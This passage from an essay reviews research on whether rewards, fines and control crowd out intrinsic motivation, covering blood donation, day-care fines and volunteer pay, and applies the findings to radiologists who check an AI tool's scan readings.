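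Falk and Kosfeld's result has proved weaker in later tests. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times and largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed. In Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's terms, control crowded out some generosity, but the crowding out was usually not strong. The hidden costs outweighed the benefits when Ziegelmeyer and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee, so that the choices had no financial consequences, perhaps because people resent control more when acting on their resentment costs them nothing.

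### Norms as shared expectations

A norm can also collapse while everyone's attitude stays the same. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point in the 1970s with *threshold models*, in which each person does something only if enough others do it.

In a hypothetical department, ten radiologists know how many of them read the unmarked scans in full last week. Each has a threshold, which is the lowest count at which she will read in full this week. Two have a threshold of 0, so they always read in full. The other eight have thresholds of 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 8.

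If all ten read in full one week, all ten will do so the next. The department can also recover from a small lapse. If two people skip a week, eight still read in full, which is enough for all ten to do so the next week. But suppose a backlog leads three of the radiologists with a threshold of 8 to skip a week. Seven is too few for anyone with that threshold, so only five people read in full the next week. Five is too few for the radiologists with thresholds of 6 and 7, which leaves three. The week after that, only the two who always read in full still do, and the number stays at two.

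The backlog lasted only a week, but the others do not go back to reading in full once it is cleared. To restore the old norm, the head of department would have to persuade six more people to read in full in the same week. If she persuaded only five, the number reading in full would fall from seven to five, then three, and back to two. Persuading people a few at a time would therefore fail, but a temporary rule could work. If she required everyone to read in full for one week, all ten would continue after the rule ended.

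Whether a lapse lasts depends on how the thresholds are spread. If they were 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the department would recover from any lapse. No hospital knows its radiologists' thresholds, and real people do not count their colleagues so exactly. The example shows that a small, temporary push can do lasting damage, but not how often that happens.

Bénabou and Tirole's model suggests why people might have thresholds. Where most people are public-spirited, someone who skips a duty that nearly everyone performs looks like one of the few who don't care. Once many people skip it, skipping reveals much less about any one of them. In one of their examples, the reputational gain from taking part is twice as large when nearly everyone does as when hardly anyone does. Both high and low participation can then sustain themselves, even if nobody values conformity for its own sake.

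They also find that this is more likely when people can shirk unnoticed, as radiologists can. If colleagues assume that radiologists usually sign after only a glance, one who reads everything gets little credit for it and so has less reason to do it.

### What could happen without money

The wish not to look greedy matters only when there is something to gain, so a tool that pays nobody cannot trigger it. The other mechanisms can work without money, but none of the experiments above involved people who check an AI.

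Threats, deadlines and pressured goals can reduce intrinsic motivation just as rewards can, according to *Self-determination theory* (2011), a Wikiversity chapter that summarises the psychological research. A target for turnaround times might therefore reduce the radiologist's motivation even without a reward, whether a manager or software enforces it. If the tool only marks suspect regions, she can still look wherever she likes, but she may experience it as control if it also sets the order and pace of her work. A tool that showed her which bleeds she had found by herself would give her the kind of feedback that tends to increase interest.

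A new technology can reduce the reputation people earn from a good deed by making the deed harder to see. Bénabou and Tirole cite Funk's research on the introduction of postal voting in Switzerland. Voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had voted. Turnout did not rise overall, and in small communes it fell. An AI tool could affect a radiologist's reputation in a similar way. When the department catches a bleed, her colleagues may not know whether she or the tool spotted it, so the catch earns her less respect. This could happen without any new payment or measurement by the hospital.

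The tool alone is less likely to trigger Sliwka's mechanism. If a regional health authority buys the same tool for every hospital, the purchase reveals nothing about the radiologists in this one. If their own manager decides to log how long each of them keeps a scan open, that could reveal much more, because they may take it as a sign that she has caught people skipping.

In a threshold model, it doesn't matter why the first few people stop. They might be radiologists like those in Team A, who read less because the tool is almost always right and would start again if they had reason to doubt it. If enough of them stop reading in full, colleagues who would otherwise have continued could stop too. Some of those colleagues might not resume full reading when the tool proved unreliable, unless they saw enough others resume.

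## What paying blood donors does to donation

The debate about whether money can drive out good motives began largely with blood donation. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social scientist Richard Titmuss compared blood services in the United States, which depended mostly on paid donors, with those in Britain, where donors were unpaid. He argued that unpaid donation was better in quality, cost and moral value, according to *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013).

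Titmuss based his argument about quality on American doctors' reports of donors who had concealed an infection or a drug addiction. Paid donors have a reason to conceal such things, because an honest answer may cost them the fee. He also claimed that countries with paid donors spent more on each unit of blood because they wasted more of it and had higher administrative costs. His moral argument was that payment limits people's freedom to give out of regard for others. He wrote that commercial blood donation "represses the expression of altruism, erodes the sense of community" (quoted in Goette and Stutzer, 2019, *Blood Donations and Incentives*). He had little evidence for this beyond a survey from the Soviet Union, which had introduced payments. Only 72% of donors there said they would keep giving if the payments stopped, and only half said they would give as often.

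Titmuss is best known for a different claim, that paying donors would reduce the blood supply, though according to Niza and colleagues he never predicted this. Economists nevertheless took a fall in supply as the sign of crowding out, and most later studies measured supply. The evidence is therefore much better on how many people donate when they are rewarded than on whether they tell the truth about their health.

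### The Gothenburg experiment

The experiment most often cited in support of Titmuss is small. Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, recruited students at Gothenburg University, mostly at the end of large classes. They excluded existing donors and people who knew they could not give blood, which left 262 students. Sweden does not allow payment for blood, so the researchers instead offered payment for taking the health examination required of every new donor. They offered one group nothing, a second 50 Swedish kronor (about $7), and a third a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity.

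| Share who agreed to become donors | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor, with the option to give it to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | about a third | about a third | about a third |

Among all students, none of these differences is statistically significant. If the three groups were about equal in size, the fall from 43% to 33% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so the payment could have done anything from cutting recruitment by 24 points to raising it by 4.

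The experiment is known mainly for its results among women. The fall from 52% to 30% is significant at the 5% level in a simple comparison, but only at the 10% level after controlling for the students' faculty. The researchers had not predicted a difference between the sexes, so it is more likely to be due to chance than if they had. The same pattern did appear among women in all three faculties sampled. But Niza and colleagues report that studies with more statistical power did not reproduce it, and Goette and Stutzer found no significant difference between men and women among several thousand Swiss donors, although their estimates for each sex are imprecise.

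For anyone designing a reward, the charity option is the more useful part of the experiment. Of the 39 students in that group who agreed to the examination, 29 gave the money away. Mellström and Johannesson expected the option to help because it lets people take part without seeming to do it for the money, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model. The setting gave students some reason to care how they looked to others. Those who refused left the room, while those who agreed stayed to fill in a form and then took a bus to the hospital together. However, the researchers counted agreements to be examined, and candidates did not hear until about a month later whether they could donate.

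### Trials with real donations

Goette and Stutzer tested rewards on people who already gave blood without pay. In the summer of 2006, the Zurich blood service sent invitations to 11,320 past donors, whom it had never offered a reward. Some received the usual letter. Others also received a postcard about summer shortages, which either just appealed for help, offered a free cholesterol test worth 15 francs, or offered a lottery ticket worth 5 francs. The offers arrived privately by post, and the donors did not know they were in an experiment.

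The lottery ticket raised the share who donated by 5.6 percentage points, from a base of 46%. The cholesterol test cost three times as much and had no significant effect. All of the ticket's effect came from people who had responded to no more than two of their last four invitations, whose donation rate rose by about 8 points from a base of roughly 30%. The ticket made no significant difference among people who had responded to at least three.

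That last result fits two explanations. The ticket may have crowded out some of the regular donors' motivation but attracted them by about as much, so their donations didn't fall. Or most regular donors may have already decided whether to give, so 5 francs changed few of their decisions. Because the summer's figures couldn't distinguish between the two, Goette and Stutzer followed donations for another 15 months. If the tickets had weakened donors' motivation, donations should have fallen once the tickets stopped. They found no drop, and for donors as a whole their estimates were precise enough to rule out even a small one.

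*Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) combined records from nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives with a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them further, without raising the proportion of people turned away as ineligible. In another Red Cross experiment, *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), people offered gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 were more likely to give blood, and larger amounts had larger effects. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives* (Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, 2012), a randomised trial in Argentina, found that only higher-value rewards increased donations, and that they did not make the blood less safe.

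Reviews of this research disagree more than the individual trials do. Niza and colleagues found seven randomised studies with 93,328 participants and could pool five of them. The combined odds ratio was 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.63. If 46 of every 100 people invited normally donate, this would mean about 51 donate when offered a reward, with an interval from 44 to 58. Niza and colleagues conclude that incentives had no impact and that Titmuss was right to call them inefficient, since they cost money and bring in no more blood. The interval is too wide to support so firm a conclusion, because a rise as large as the one in Zurich falls well within it, but it does make a large fall unlikely.

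Macis, Lacetera and Slonim published a review of field studies in 2013. In a World Bank blog post about it, Macis reports that 18 of the 19 rewards studied increased donation, the exception being the Zurich cholesterol test. The three economists had run several of the studies themselves. Their review included studies without random assignment and counted successes, whereas Niza and colleagues averaged the sizes of the effects.

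A later and larger review reached a conclusion closer to that of Niza and colleagues. *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of incentive- and non-incentive-based interventions* (Irving, Harris and colleagues, 2020) examined 28 trials and found no evidence that monetary incentives increased donation, though with considerable uncertainty. Other rewards worked only among existing donors. But the review treated all sums of money as equivalent, which would hide the effect of the amount seen in the American and Argentine trials. The most effective interventions included a telephone call. A call alone roughly doubled the odds that someone would donate, and a letter followed by a call tripled them.

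Rewards seldom reduced donations in these trials, which are a good test of that question. The trials are a weaker test of crowding out in Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's broader sense, because a reward can weaken donors' motives and still bring in more blood.

### Donations that moved and motives that weakened

A reward can increase donations in one place by drawing donors away from another. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found that a substantial part of the increase at Red Cross drives with rewards came from people who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive that offered none. They also found that more valuable rewards attracted more donors overall and drew more people away from neighbouring drives. Suppose gift cards raise attendance at one drive from 100 to 120, and 8 of the additional 20 donors would have given blood in the next town. The organiser reports a gain of 20, but the Red Cross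 has gained only 12.

The donors missing from the neighbouring drive were still giving blood elsewhere. That drive's records alone would show only that fewer people gave blood where nobody paid them to, which is also what a loss of motivation would look like. To find out whether donors lost motivation or went elsewhere, a researcher has to track individual donors across drives.

Donations can also move in time. *Rewarding Volunteers* found that the gift cards led some people to change when they gave, with no long-term effect on how much they gave. Goette and Stutzer show with a simple model how to distinguish a shift of this kind from a weakened motive. In the model, a person gives blood if

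c < v + m

where c is what the visit costs her in time and trouble that day, v is the benefit she gets from helping, and m is the value of the reward. Having donated recently may change v. If she feels she has done her part for now, her benefit falls to α × v the next time, with α below 1. If donating becomes a habit, α is above 1.

They work through an example in which a temporary reward raises donation by 10 percentage points. With α at 0.5, donation falls more than 4 points below normal in the next period and then swings back towards its usual level, and the service loses about 3 of the 10 points it gained. With α at 2, donation is still 2.5 points above normal in the next period, and the service gains about 3 more points. In both cases the effect fades. If the reward had damaged v itself, donation would settle permanently below its old level.

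The Zurich donors showed no dip, temporary or lasting. This result has one weakness. The blood service insisted on treating everyone at a centre alike, so donors whose letters had not mentioned a lottery ticket also received one when they arrived. Goette and Stutzer regard this as an advantage, because psychologists have found that unexpected rewards leave motivation intact. But in *Rewarding Altruism?*, a 2011 version of the Red Cross gift-card study, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reported that people given a surprise reward were less likely to donate afterwards than people given none. If surprise tickets had the same effect in Zurich, motivation could have fallen in both groups, and comparing them would not have shown it. This is only a possibility, and the later version of the Red Cross study reports no long-term effects.

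Evidence from Italy also counts against lasting damage. Employees there can take a paid day off when they give blood, a much larger reward than a lottery ticket. Lacetera and Macis (2012), in *Time for Blood*, found that donors who lost the right to the day off still gave more often than they had before they gained it. These donors seem more likely to have formed a habit of giving than to have lost their motive for it.

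A recent Belgian experiment shows one activity displacing another. Donors at the Belgian Red Cross in Flanders normally receive one thank-you coupon, worth €1.50, for giving blood and two for giving plasma, the liquid part of blood. Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert (*Small Quasi-Cash Rewards*, 2025) randomly divided twelve donation centres into three groups of four. For nine months, the newsletters of two groups told donors about the existing coupons. For six of those months, one of these groups also gave a third coupon for plasma.

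Telling donors about the existing coupons raised plasma donations by an average of 4.6% a month. The third coupon raised them by a further 7.1%, but blood donations at the same centres fell by 3.3%. These percentages have different bases, so the net effect depends on how much blood and plasma a centre usually collects. A centre that usually takes 3,000 blood donations and 1,000 plasma donations a month would gain 71 plasma donations and lose 99 blood donations. Total donations fall when a centre takes more than about 2.15 blood donations for every plasma donation. The Red Cross may still prefer the new mix if it is short of plasma.

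Nothing in this suggests that the coupon made people less generous. When Bruers and colleagues surveyed a representative sample, the most plausible explanations were that donors wanted to return the favour and that they took the third coupon as a sign that plasma was needed. A donor who reads it that way switches from blood to plasma because she wants to help. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only four centres, however many donors each centre had. The trial's registration, *Small quasi-cash rewards for plasma donations* (2024), lists the shift from blood to plasma among its hypotheses, but the researchers filed it ten months after the trial ended.

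### Cash, coupons and gifts to others

In Zurich, the less valuable reward worked and the more expensive one did not, so a reward's monetary value is a poor guide to its effect. Surveys of what people want are also a poor guide. Macis points out that cholesterol tests and health checks were among the most popular rewards in earlier surveys. Survey evidence against cash is doubtful for the same reason. Niza and colleagues describe a survey of 467 donors in an Italian town who said they would stop giving if they received €10 in cash, but not if they received a voucher of the same value. No trial has shown how many of them would actually have stopped.

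The rewards in the field studies mostly looked like thanks. The Zurich postcard offered the lottery ticket "in appreciation of your donation", and Macis suggests that tokens of appreciation may strengthen donors' motives where a payment would weaken them. If he is right, the success of gift cards and lottery tickets is weak evidence of what a plain cash fee would do. Goette and Stutzer recommend rewards as a stopgap during shortages and warn that donors might take a permanent scheme as evidence that the blood service is not altruistic.

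Rewards that go to someone else have now been tested on a much larger scale than in Gothenburg. In *Matching-Gift Incentives and Blood Donation*, Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at 344 blood drives in Granada, Spain, with 21,888 participants. For each attempt to give blood, the organisers pledged a contribution to children in developing countries. The pledges raised donation rates by about 5% on average, and pledges of food for a day or a week worked best. Repeated exposure strengthened the effect, especially among people who had donated under a pledge before, whereas one would expect the effect to weaken if the pledges had been eroding the motive to donate.

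China has tried combining public recognition with privileges. Under its "honour model", frequent donors receive a card for free bus travel and free outpatient consultations. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of shifting blood donation policy from gift to honour model*, compared provinces with and without the scheme between 2012 and 2018. They estimate that it had raised donations by 3.55% by the end of its second year and by 7.70% by the end of its fifth (confidence interval 2.42% to 12.98%), with no significant change in the share of donors who passed the health screening. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, only Zhejiang (2014), Jiangsu (2017) and Hebei (2018) introduced the scheme in that period. The fifth-year estimate therefore depends on Zhejiang alone. Free bus travel and consultations are also worth money, so the study can't show that the honour, rather than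 these benefits, raised donations.

The same reward may have different effects in different countries. Graf, Suanet and colleagues (2023) analysed the donation behaviour of 26,000 people in 28 European countries in *Social norms offer explanation for inconsistent effects of incentives on prosocial behavior*. Payments and time off work were associated with more donation where they fitted existing norms. This is a correlation, and countries may adopt the rewards that their donors already accept. The pattern would still help explain why experiments in different places disagree.

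Many blood services give donors valuable rewards but avoid calling them "payment". The World Health Organization has recommended since 1997 that all blood come from unpaid volunteers, yet *Blood donor incentives across 63 countries* (2023) found that half of the countries surveyed used high-value incentives. The Faculty Lounge's *New Paper* (2026) describes an essay on thirteen countries whose donors may receive €60 as an "expense allowance", a chance to win a $7,000 gift card, or extra points on a child's school exam. Donors in these systems can accept something valuable and still regard their blood as a gift. Avoiding the word "payment" may help preserve their motive to give, although nobody has tested this by giving donors the same sum under two different names.

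### From giving blood to checking scans

Blood donation offers less support than its reputation suggests for the argument's second premise, that incentives can weaken motives of this kind. The clearest case is a group of Swedish women, but nobody predicted their reaction and larger studies did not find it again. This might encourage a hospital that wanted to reward careful reading, but giving blood is easier to reward than checking an AI's work.

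A blood service can verify each donation because a nurse fills the bag and a laboratory tests the contents, so a reward for donating goes only to people who have donated. A signed radiology report doesn't give a hospital the same proof that the radiologist read the scan.

Titmuss's argument about quality is therefore closer to the radiologist's situation than his more famous claim about quantity. He worried that donors would supply what the service pays for but conceal something more important. The evidence for blood is fairly reassuring, but it comes from services that guard against this problem. They test the blood, and Macis notes that they typically reward anyone who turns up, so donors have less reason to lie about an illness. Only two of the trials that Niza and colleagues reviewed measured quality, and both involved previous donors, whereas Titmuss worried mostly about new ones. In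 one of the two, a free cholesterol test increased the share of donations that the service had to reject.

Giving blood is also an occasional decision. Swedish donors give three or four times a year, usually after an invitation, and a small reward can be enough to persuade them on the day. But a radiologist decides how closely to look at an image hundreds of times a week, often when she is tired and without anyone asking her to. The people who responded to the Zurich lottery ticket were also those who seldom gave. Regular donors, who most resemble the careful radiologists a hospital depends on, didn't respond.

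Displacement may be the finding that applies most directly to oversight. The Belgian Red Cross counts both blood and plasma donations, so it could see that offering an extra coupon for plasma had reduced blood donations. A hospital that pays a bonus for fast reports doesn't count careful readings, so it couldn't see a similar loss in its data.

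## Fines, volunteers and the wider record on incentives

Rewards seldom reduced blood donation, but a small fine for collecting children late from day care in Haifa, Israel, roughly doubled late collection. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centres there for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents had agreed to collect their children by four o'clock, but the contract specified no consequence for lateness. When a parent was late, a teacher stayed with the child, which new teachers knew was part of the job. Parents rarely came after half past four.

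For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six of the ten centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine, while the other four never had one. The six posted a notice setting the fine at 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter earned about that much in 30 to 40 minutes. The fine went to the owner with the monthly fees, so the teacher who waited got nothing extra. Twelve weeks later, the centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

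The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the study's weekly counts.

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | Rest of the fine (weeks 9–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fined centres | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four other centres | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Over the whole period of the fine, the fined centres each averaged about 16 late pick-ups a week, twice as many as before. Each centre had about 34 children and opened five days a week, so late pick-ups rose from roughly one in twenty to one in ten. Most parents still came on time on most days. The rate stayed almost the same after the centres withdrew the fine.

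Ten centres is a small sample, but the result did not come from one or two unusual ones. Late arrivals rose by more than five a week in every fined centre and by less than one a week in every other centre. If the fine had made no difference, the chance that six centres picked at random from the ten would be the six with the largest increases is 1 in 210. The researchers left out two of the original twelve centres, which had incomplete records, and this weakens the calculation a little. They do not claim that every fine would have the same effect, and they expect a very large one would have kept parents punctual.

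### Why the parents came later

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and accept that their data cannot refute either.

In one explanation, the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour, and most people try not to take advantage of a favour. The fine turned it into a service with a price, and people don't feel guilty about buying a service. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high when the fine ended, since parents could have gone back to seeing the extra time as a favour. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They concede that the account needs three norms to explain three facts.

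In the other explanation, parents are selfish throughout and learn about the owner from the fine. At first they do not know whether she is strict enough to expel a child or so mild that she would at most charge a fine, so they avoid being late too often. When she introduces a fine, they conclude that she is mild. Being late is worth more to them than 10 shekels, so they come late more often. They still know that she is mild after she withdraws the fine, so they keep coming late. This accounts for all three stages without extra assumptions. It also fits the gradual rise in lateness, because parents would need time to test how the centre reacted. Late arrivals in the fined centres fell to an average of 6.5 in the first week of the fine and reached 17 only in the fourth.

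Only the first explanation involves a lost norm. In the second, parents never felt any consideration for the teacher and lose only their fear of an unknown punishment. The argument's second premise is about motives such as duty, so the day-care study supports it only if the first explanation is at least partly right. The two explanations also call for different remedies. A credible threat of expulsion would make parents punctual again if they had merely learned that the owner was mild, but it would not restore a lost sense that they owed the teacher some consideration. A hospital that mildly reprimanded radiologists for unread scans could face either problem, because the radiologists might feel that the reprimand settled the matter or might learn that nothing worse would follow.

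Gneezy and Rustichini also mention a third possibility, which resembles the threshold models of norms. If one parent is already late, the teacher has to stay anyway, so a second late parent causes her almost no extra inconvenience. Lateness could therefore sustain itself once it became common. The fine might have made it common at the centres, in which case withdrawing the fine would not have reversed the change.

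### A survey with the opposite result

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues surveyed people online about the day-care situation and found that fines worked as deterrents. They recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked how they would behave as parents. A second survey asked about declaring income for tax. In both, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of two fines or to a measure based on social norms. Respondents expected that both they and others would break the rule less often under a fine. Once the fine ended, their answers returned to their original levels.

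Metcalf and colleagues also asked about respondents' reasons and found very little sign that fines had displaced social motives. Respondents were not indifferent to norms in general, since the norm-based measure did influence their answers. Their concerns about unspecified consequences also did not change in the way the information explanation requires. The survey therefore supports neither of the main explanations for what happened in Haifa.

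Survey answers are weaker evidence about behaviour, though, because people tend to expect incentives to work even when they don't. In *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), 160 students each received 60 shekels for attending a 50-question test. Those offered nothing more averaged 28 correct answers. The average was 23 among those offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, and between 34 and 35 among those offered one shekel or three. The difference between 28 and 23 narrowly misses the usual 5% standard of significance. The researchers then told 53 other students that they would earn a shekel for each correct answer a partner gave, and asked whether they wanted to give the partner a tenth of it. Forty-six chose to pay, although partners paid that little had done worse than those paid nothing. Survey respondents who predict that a fine will deter them may be relying on the same belief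 in incentives.

People answering a survey also have no time to learn. Someone who studied the Haifa centres for only the first week of the fine would have concluded that the fine worked.

But people do sometimes report in surveys that money would put them off. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, describe a 1993 Swiss survey in which 50.8% of respondents said they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community. When the interviewers added that parliament had decided to compensate every resident, only 24.6% said they would. The offers ranged from 2,500 to 7,500 francs a year, roughly two to six weeks' income for a typical household, and the amount made no significant difference. Hypothetical questions can therefore reveal a reaction against money, so Metcalf and colleagues' failure to find one deserves some weight.

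The day-care field study is the better evidence that lateness rose, since it counted real parents who did not know anyone was studying them. It provides little evidence about why lateness rose, because nobody asked the parents. The study shows that a small fine can backfire, but it does not establish whether the fine did so by destroying a norm.

### Paying volunteers

Volunteers resemble overseers more closely than late parents do, because they keep doing a job that depends partly on their goodwill. In the best-known study of how pay affects volunteers, *Does Pay Motivate Volunteers?* (1999), Frey and Goette used Swiss survey data and found that those who received money worked less. Frey and Jegen report that receiving any payment was associated with about four fewer hours of work, while larger payments were associated with more hours. At the median payment, the reduction still outweighed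 the increase. In Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's terms, this looks like a categorical loss only partly offset by an ordinary price effect.

However, nobody assigned these payments at random. A club may start paying because it cannot find people willing to work long hours, and pay would then be associated with short hours even if paying people did not reduce their hours. Frey and Jegen maintain that such problems do not affect the results. Tassi and Voorintholt (2026), in *The effects of monetary compensation on paid volunteers*, nevertheless class the study as correlational. They also cite a 2024 comparison of similar paid and unpaid volunteers at German sports clubs, in which pay appeared to increase hours, recruitment and retention.

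Tassi and Voorintholt's own study uses a change in German tax law. In 2013 the government raised the limit on the tax-free allowance that organisations can pay volunteers from €2,100 to €2,400 a year. Volunteers who had been receiving the old maximum stood to gain, while those on smaller allowances mostly did not. Using a 5% sample of German income tax returns, Tassi and Voorintholt compared how long the two groups stayed in their positions. They found that the higher limit had no significant effect on how long volunteers stayed, and it did not change their donations or their earnings from ordinary work either.

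They suggest that paid volunteers, like unpaid ones, are motivated by the work itself or by how they see themselves, since workers in an ordinary job would be expected to respond to higher pay. A simpler explanation is that an extra €25 a month is too little to affect whether someone stays. Everyone in the study was already being paid, so it could not test what happens when an organisation first offers money, which Frey and Goette associate with a loss of effort.

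Gneezy and Rustichini tested that step with random assignment, although only for a single day's work. In *Pay Enough*, they report on 90 pairs of Israeli high-school students who went door to door collecting for charity. All the students heard a talk about the importance of the cause and knew that the researchers would publish how much each pair collected. A third of the pairs received no payment, a third were promised 1% of what they collected, and a third were promised 10%.

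| | No payment | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collected per pair, in shekels | 239 | 154 | 219 |
| Pairs that collected nothing, out of 30 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

Pairs paid 1% collected about a third less than unpaid pairs, and their reward averaged only about one and a half shekels. The difference has a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The 10% group did not differ significantly from the unpaid group. As the table suggests, much of the gap comes from pairs who hardly tried. When Gneezy and Rustichini excluded pairs who had collected less than 100 shekels, the averages were 282 for unpaid pairs and 247 for those paid 1%, and the difference was no longer significant. Yet the ten most successful unpaid pairs averaged 439 shekels, compared with 316 for the ten most successful pairs paid 1%. That difference is clearly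 significant, so the small payment may have discouraged some keen collectors too. Subgroup comparisons like these are less reliable than the main result, because researchers can choose among many of them.

A gift can have a similar effect. Chao reported in 2017 that thank-you gifts could make people less likely to donate to a charity, which fits poorly with Bénabou and Tirole's suggestion that a standard mug or umbrella does little harm. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to replicate Chao's finding, which Holzmeister and colleagues did successfully in 2024. The finding therefore has firmer support than the result for women in the Gothenburg blood experiment. But the replication was part of a project on online experiments, so it does not show how large the effect would be in an ordinary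 fundraising campaign.

It is also unclear whether such gifts make people less generous. In *Another reason for the counterintuitive effects of thank-you gifts on charitable giving*, Fang and Bian (2022) re-examined an earlier study in which researchers had attributed lower donations to weaker feelings of altruism. After adding another group of participants, they concluded that the original researchers had overlooked what people infer about how a charity uses its money. Someone who suspects that her donation will pay for mugs may give less, however much she cares about the cause. As with the day-care fine, the incentive may have changed what people believed without changing their motives.

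### How often incentives backfire

Experiments in which money backfires are memorable, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics journals, covering school grades, charitable behaviour, games and work. To compare the results, they converted each one to a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero if the incentive had no effect. The average was 0.046, which is negligible by the guideline they use (anything below 0.07).

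Even that figure is probably too high because of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour some results over others. Using one method, Cala and colleagues estimate that a significant positive result is almost three times as likely to be published as an insignificant one. Most of their corrections for this bias lower the average to about 0.02. They also found signs of selection among negative results. Of the 18 estimates closest to the threshold for a significant negative effect, 16 were on the significant side. The published record may therefore exaggerate both how well incentives work and how badly they backfire.

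The next table shows what they estimate for different settings after correcting for publication bias and allowing for differences in study design.

| Setting | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable behaviour | −0.022 | −0.090 to 0.046 |
| Work | 0.030 | −0.038 to 0.098 |
| Field experiments | −0.009 | −0.080 to 0.063 |
| Laboratory experiments | 0.072 | 0.004 to 0.141 |

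Only the laboratory estimate is distinguishable from zero. This conflicts with the IZA review of incentives for good deeds, which found negative effects mostly in laboratories and surveys. The reviews covered different kinds of behaviour, but their disagreement is a reason not to assume that crowding out is mainly a laboratory effect.

An average effect near zero could mean that people hardly respond to modest incentives, or that a price effect is cancelling out a loss of motivation. Cala and colleagues measured performance, so they cannot tell which. They point out that under the second explanation, incentives should work better on dull tasks, because people have little interest in them to lose, but the effect was about as small for dull tasks as for interesting ones. Perhaps people still have other motives for doing a dull task well. Cala and colleagues also suggest that rewards may distract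 people from their work, or that many experiments measured performance too imprecisely to detect a benefit.

The average makes it unlikely that incentives usually do serious harm. This is consistent with Esteves-Sorenson and Broce's field test, in which paid cookie tasters did not fall behind unpaid ones when their pay stopped.

Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also give reason for caution about the older psychological evidence. Across the 82 papers they reviewed, the median number of people per experimental condition was only 15. If a reward for taking part lowers the time people freely spend on a task by 0.40 standard deviations, as Deci, Koestner and Ryan estimated in their 1999 meta-analysis, an experiment with 15 people in each of two groups would detect the effect less than one time in five. The result would be significant only if the measured drop was about 0.75 standard deviations or more,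 nearly twice the true one. If journals preferred significant results, a meta-analysis of such experiments would overstate the harm. According to Cala and colleagues, none of the psychological meta-analyses had corrected for publication bias. The loss of interest that Deci and colleagues found is probably real, because it appeared in so many experiments and varied with the type of reward much as their theory predicts, but it may be smaller than they estimated.

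### More work or better work

*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), a meta-analysis of 40 years of research, found that incentives better predicted how much people did, while intrinsic motivation better predicted how well they did it. It combined 183 sets of results from schools, workplaces and physical activities, with 212,468 participants. The difference matters to a hospital, which cares more about how well its radiologists check scans than how many they check.

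The correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance ranged from 0.21 to 0.45, so differences in motivation accounted for about 4% to 20% of the differences in performance. The link held whether or not people also had an incentive. It was weaker when the incentive depended directly on performance, a pattern likened to crowding out in the abstract. But the link could weaken without anyone losing interest. If a bonus leads bored employees to work as hard as enthusiastic ones, enthusiasm no longer predicts who performs best. The correlations also don't establish that motivation improves performance, since people may enjoy a task because they are good at it.

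Cala and colleagues' results do not fit this division neatly. After their adjustments, the estimated effect of incentives was slightly larger for the quality of performance (0.052) than for its quantity (−0.007), though neither is distinguishable from zero. The two reviews drew on different studies and may have classified outcomes differently. It is still plausible that pay increases the number of signed reports more reliably than it improves the reading behind them. This would also follow from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since quantity is usually easier to measure and reward. But the experiments do not establish that pay lowers quality.

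### How long the damage lasts

Frey and Jegen concluded from the day-care study that the fine had crowded out parents' motivation "for good". But the centres recorded lateness for only four weeks after the fine ended, which is too short to show that the loss was permanent. In Meier's experiment with matched donations in Zurich, the harm to giving faded after a semester.

The broadest evidence on what happens after payments end comes from conservation. Governments and charities pay farmers, fishers and others to protect the natural resources they use, and critics have worried that these people will stop doing so once the payments end. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments in which 2,894 resource users made 44,540 decisions. On average, payments increased conservation, and after they stopped,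 people conserved no less than they would have if they had never been paid. Payments worked better when conservation benefited local users than when it benefited outsiders, but there was no clear difference after the payments ended.

These were laboratory-style experiments, although the participants made their living from real forests, fields or fisheries. Each person made about 15 decisions on average. A farmer who is paid for ten years might come to see conservation as paid work, an effect that a short experiment cannot reproduce. Vorlaufer and colleagues themselves raise doubts about how well the experiments were designed and how far their results apply elsewhere. Cala and colleagues say that most economics experiments are too short to show whether motivation suffers after an incentive ends. They add that habit could have the opposite effect, because people who have become used to doing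 something may continue without pay.

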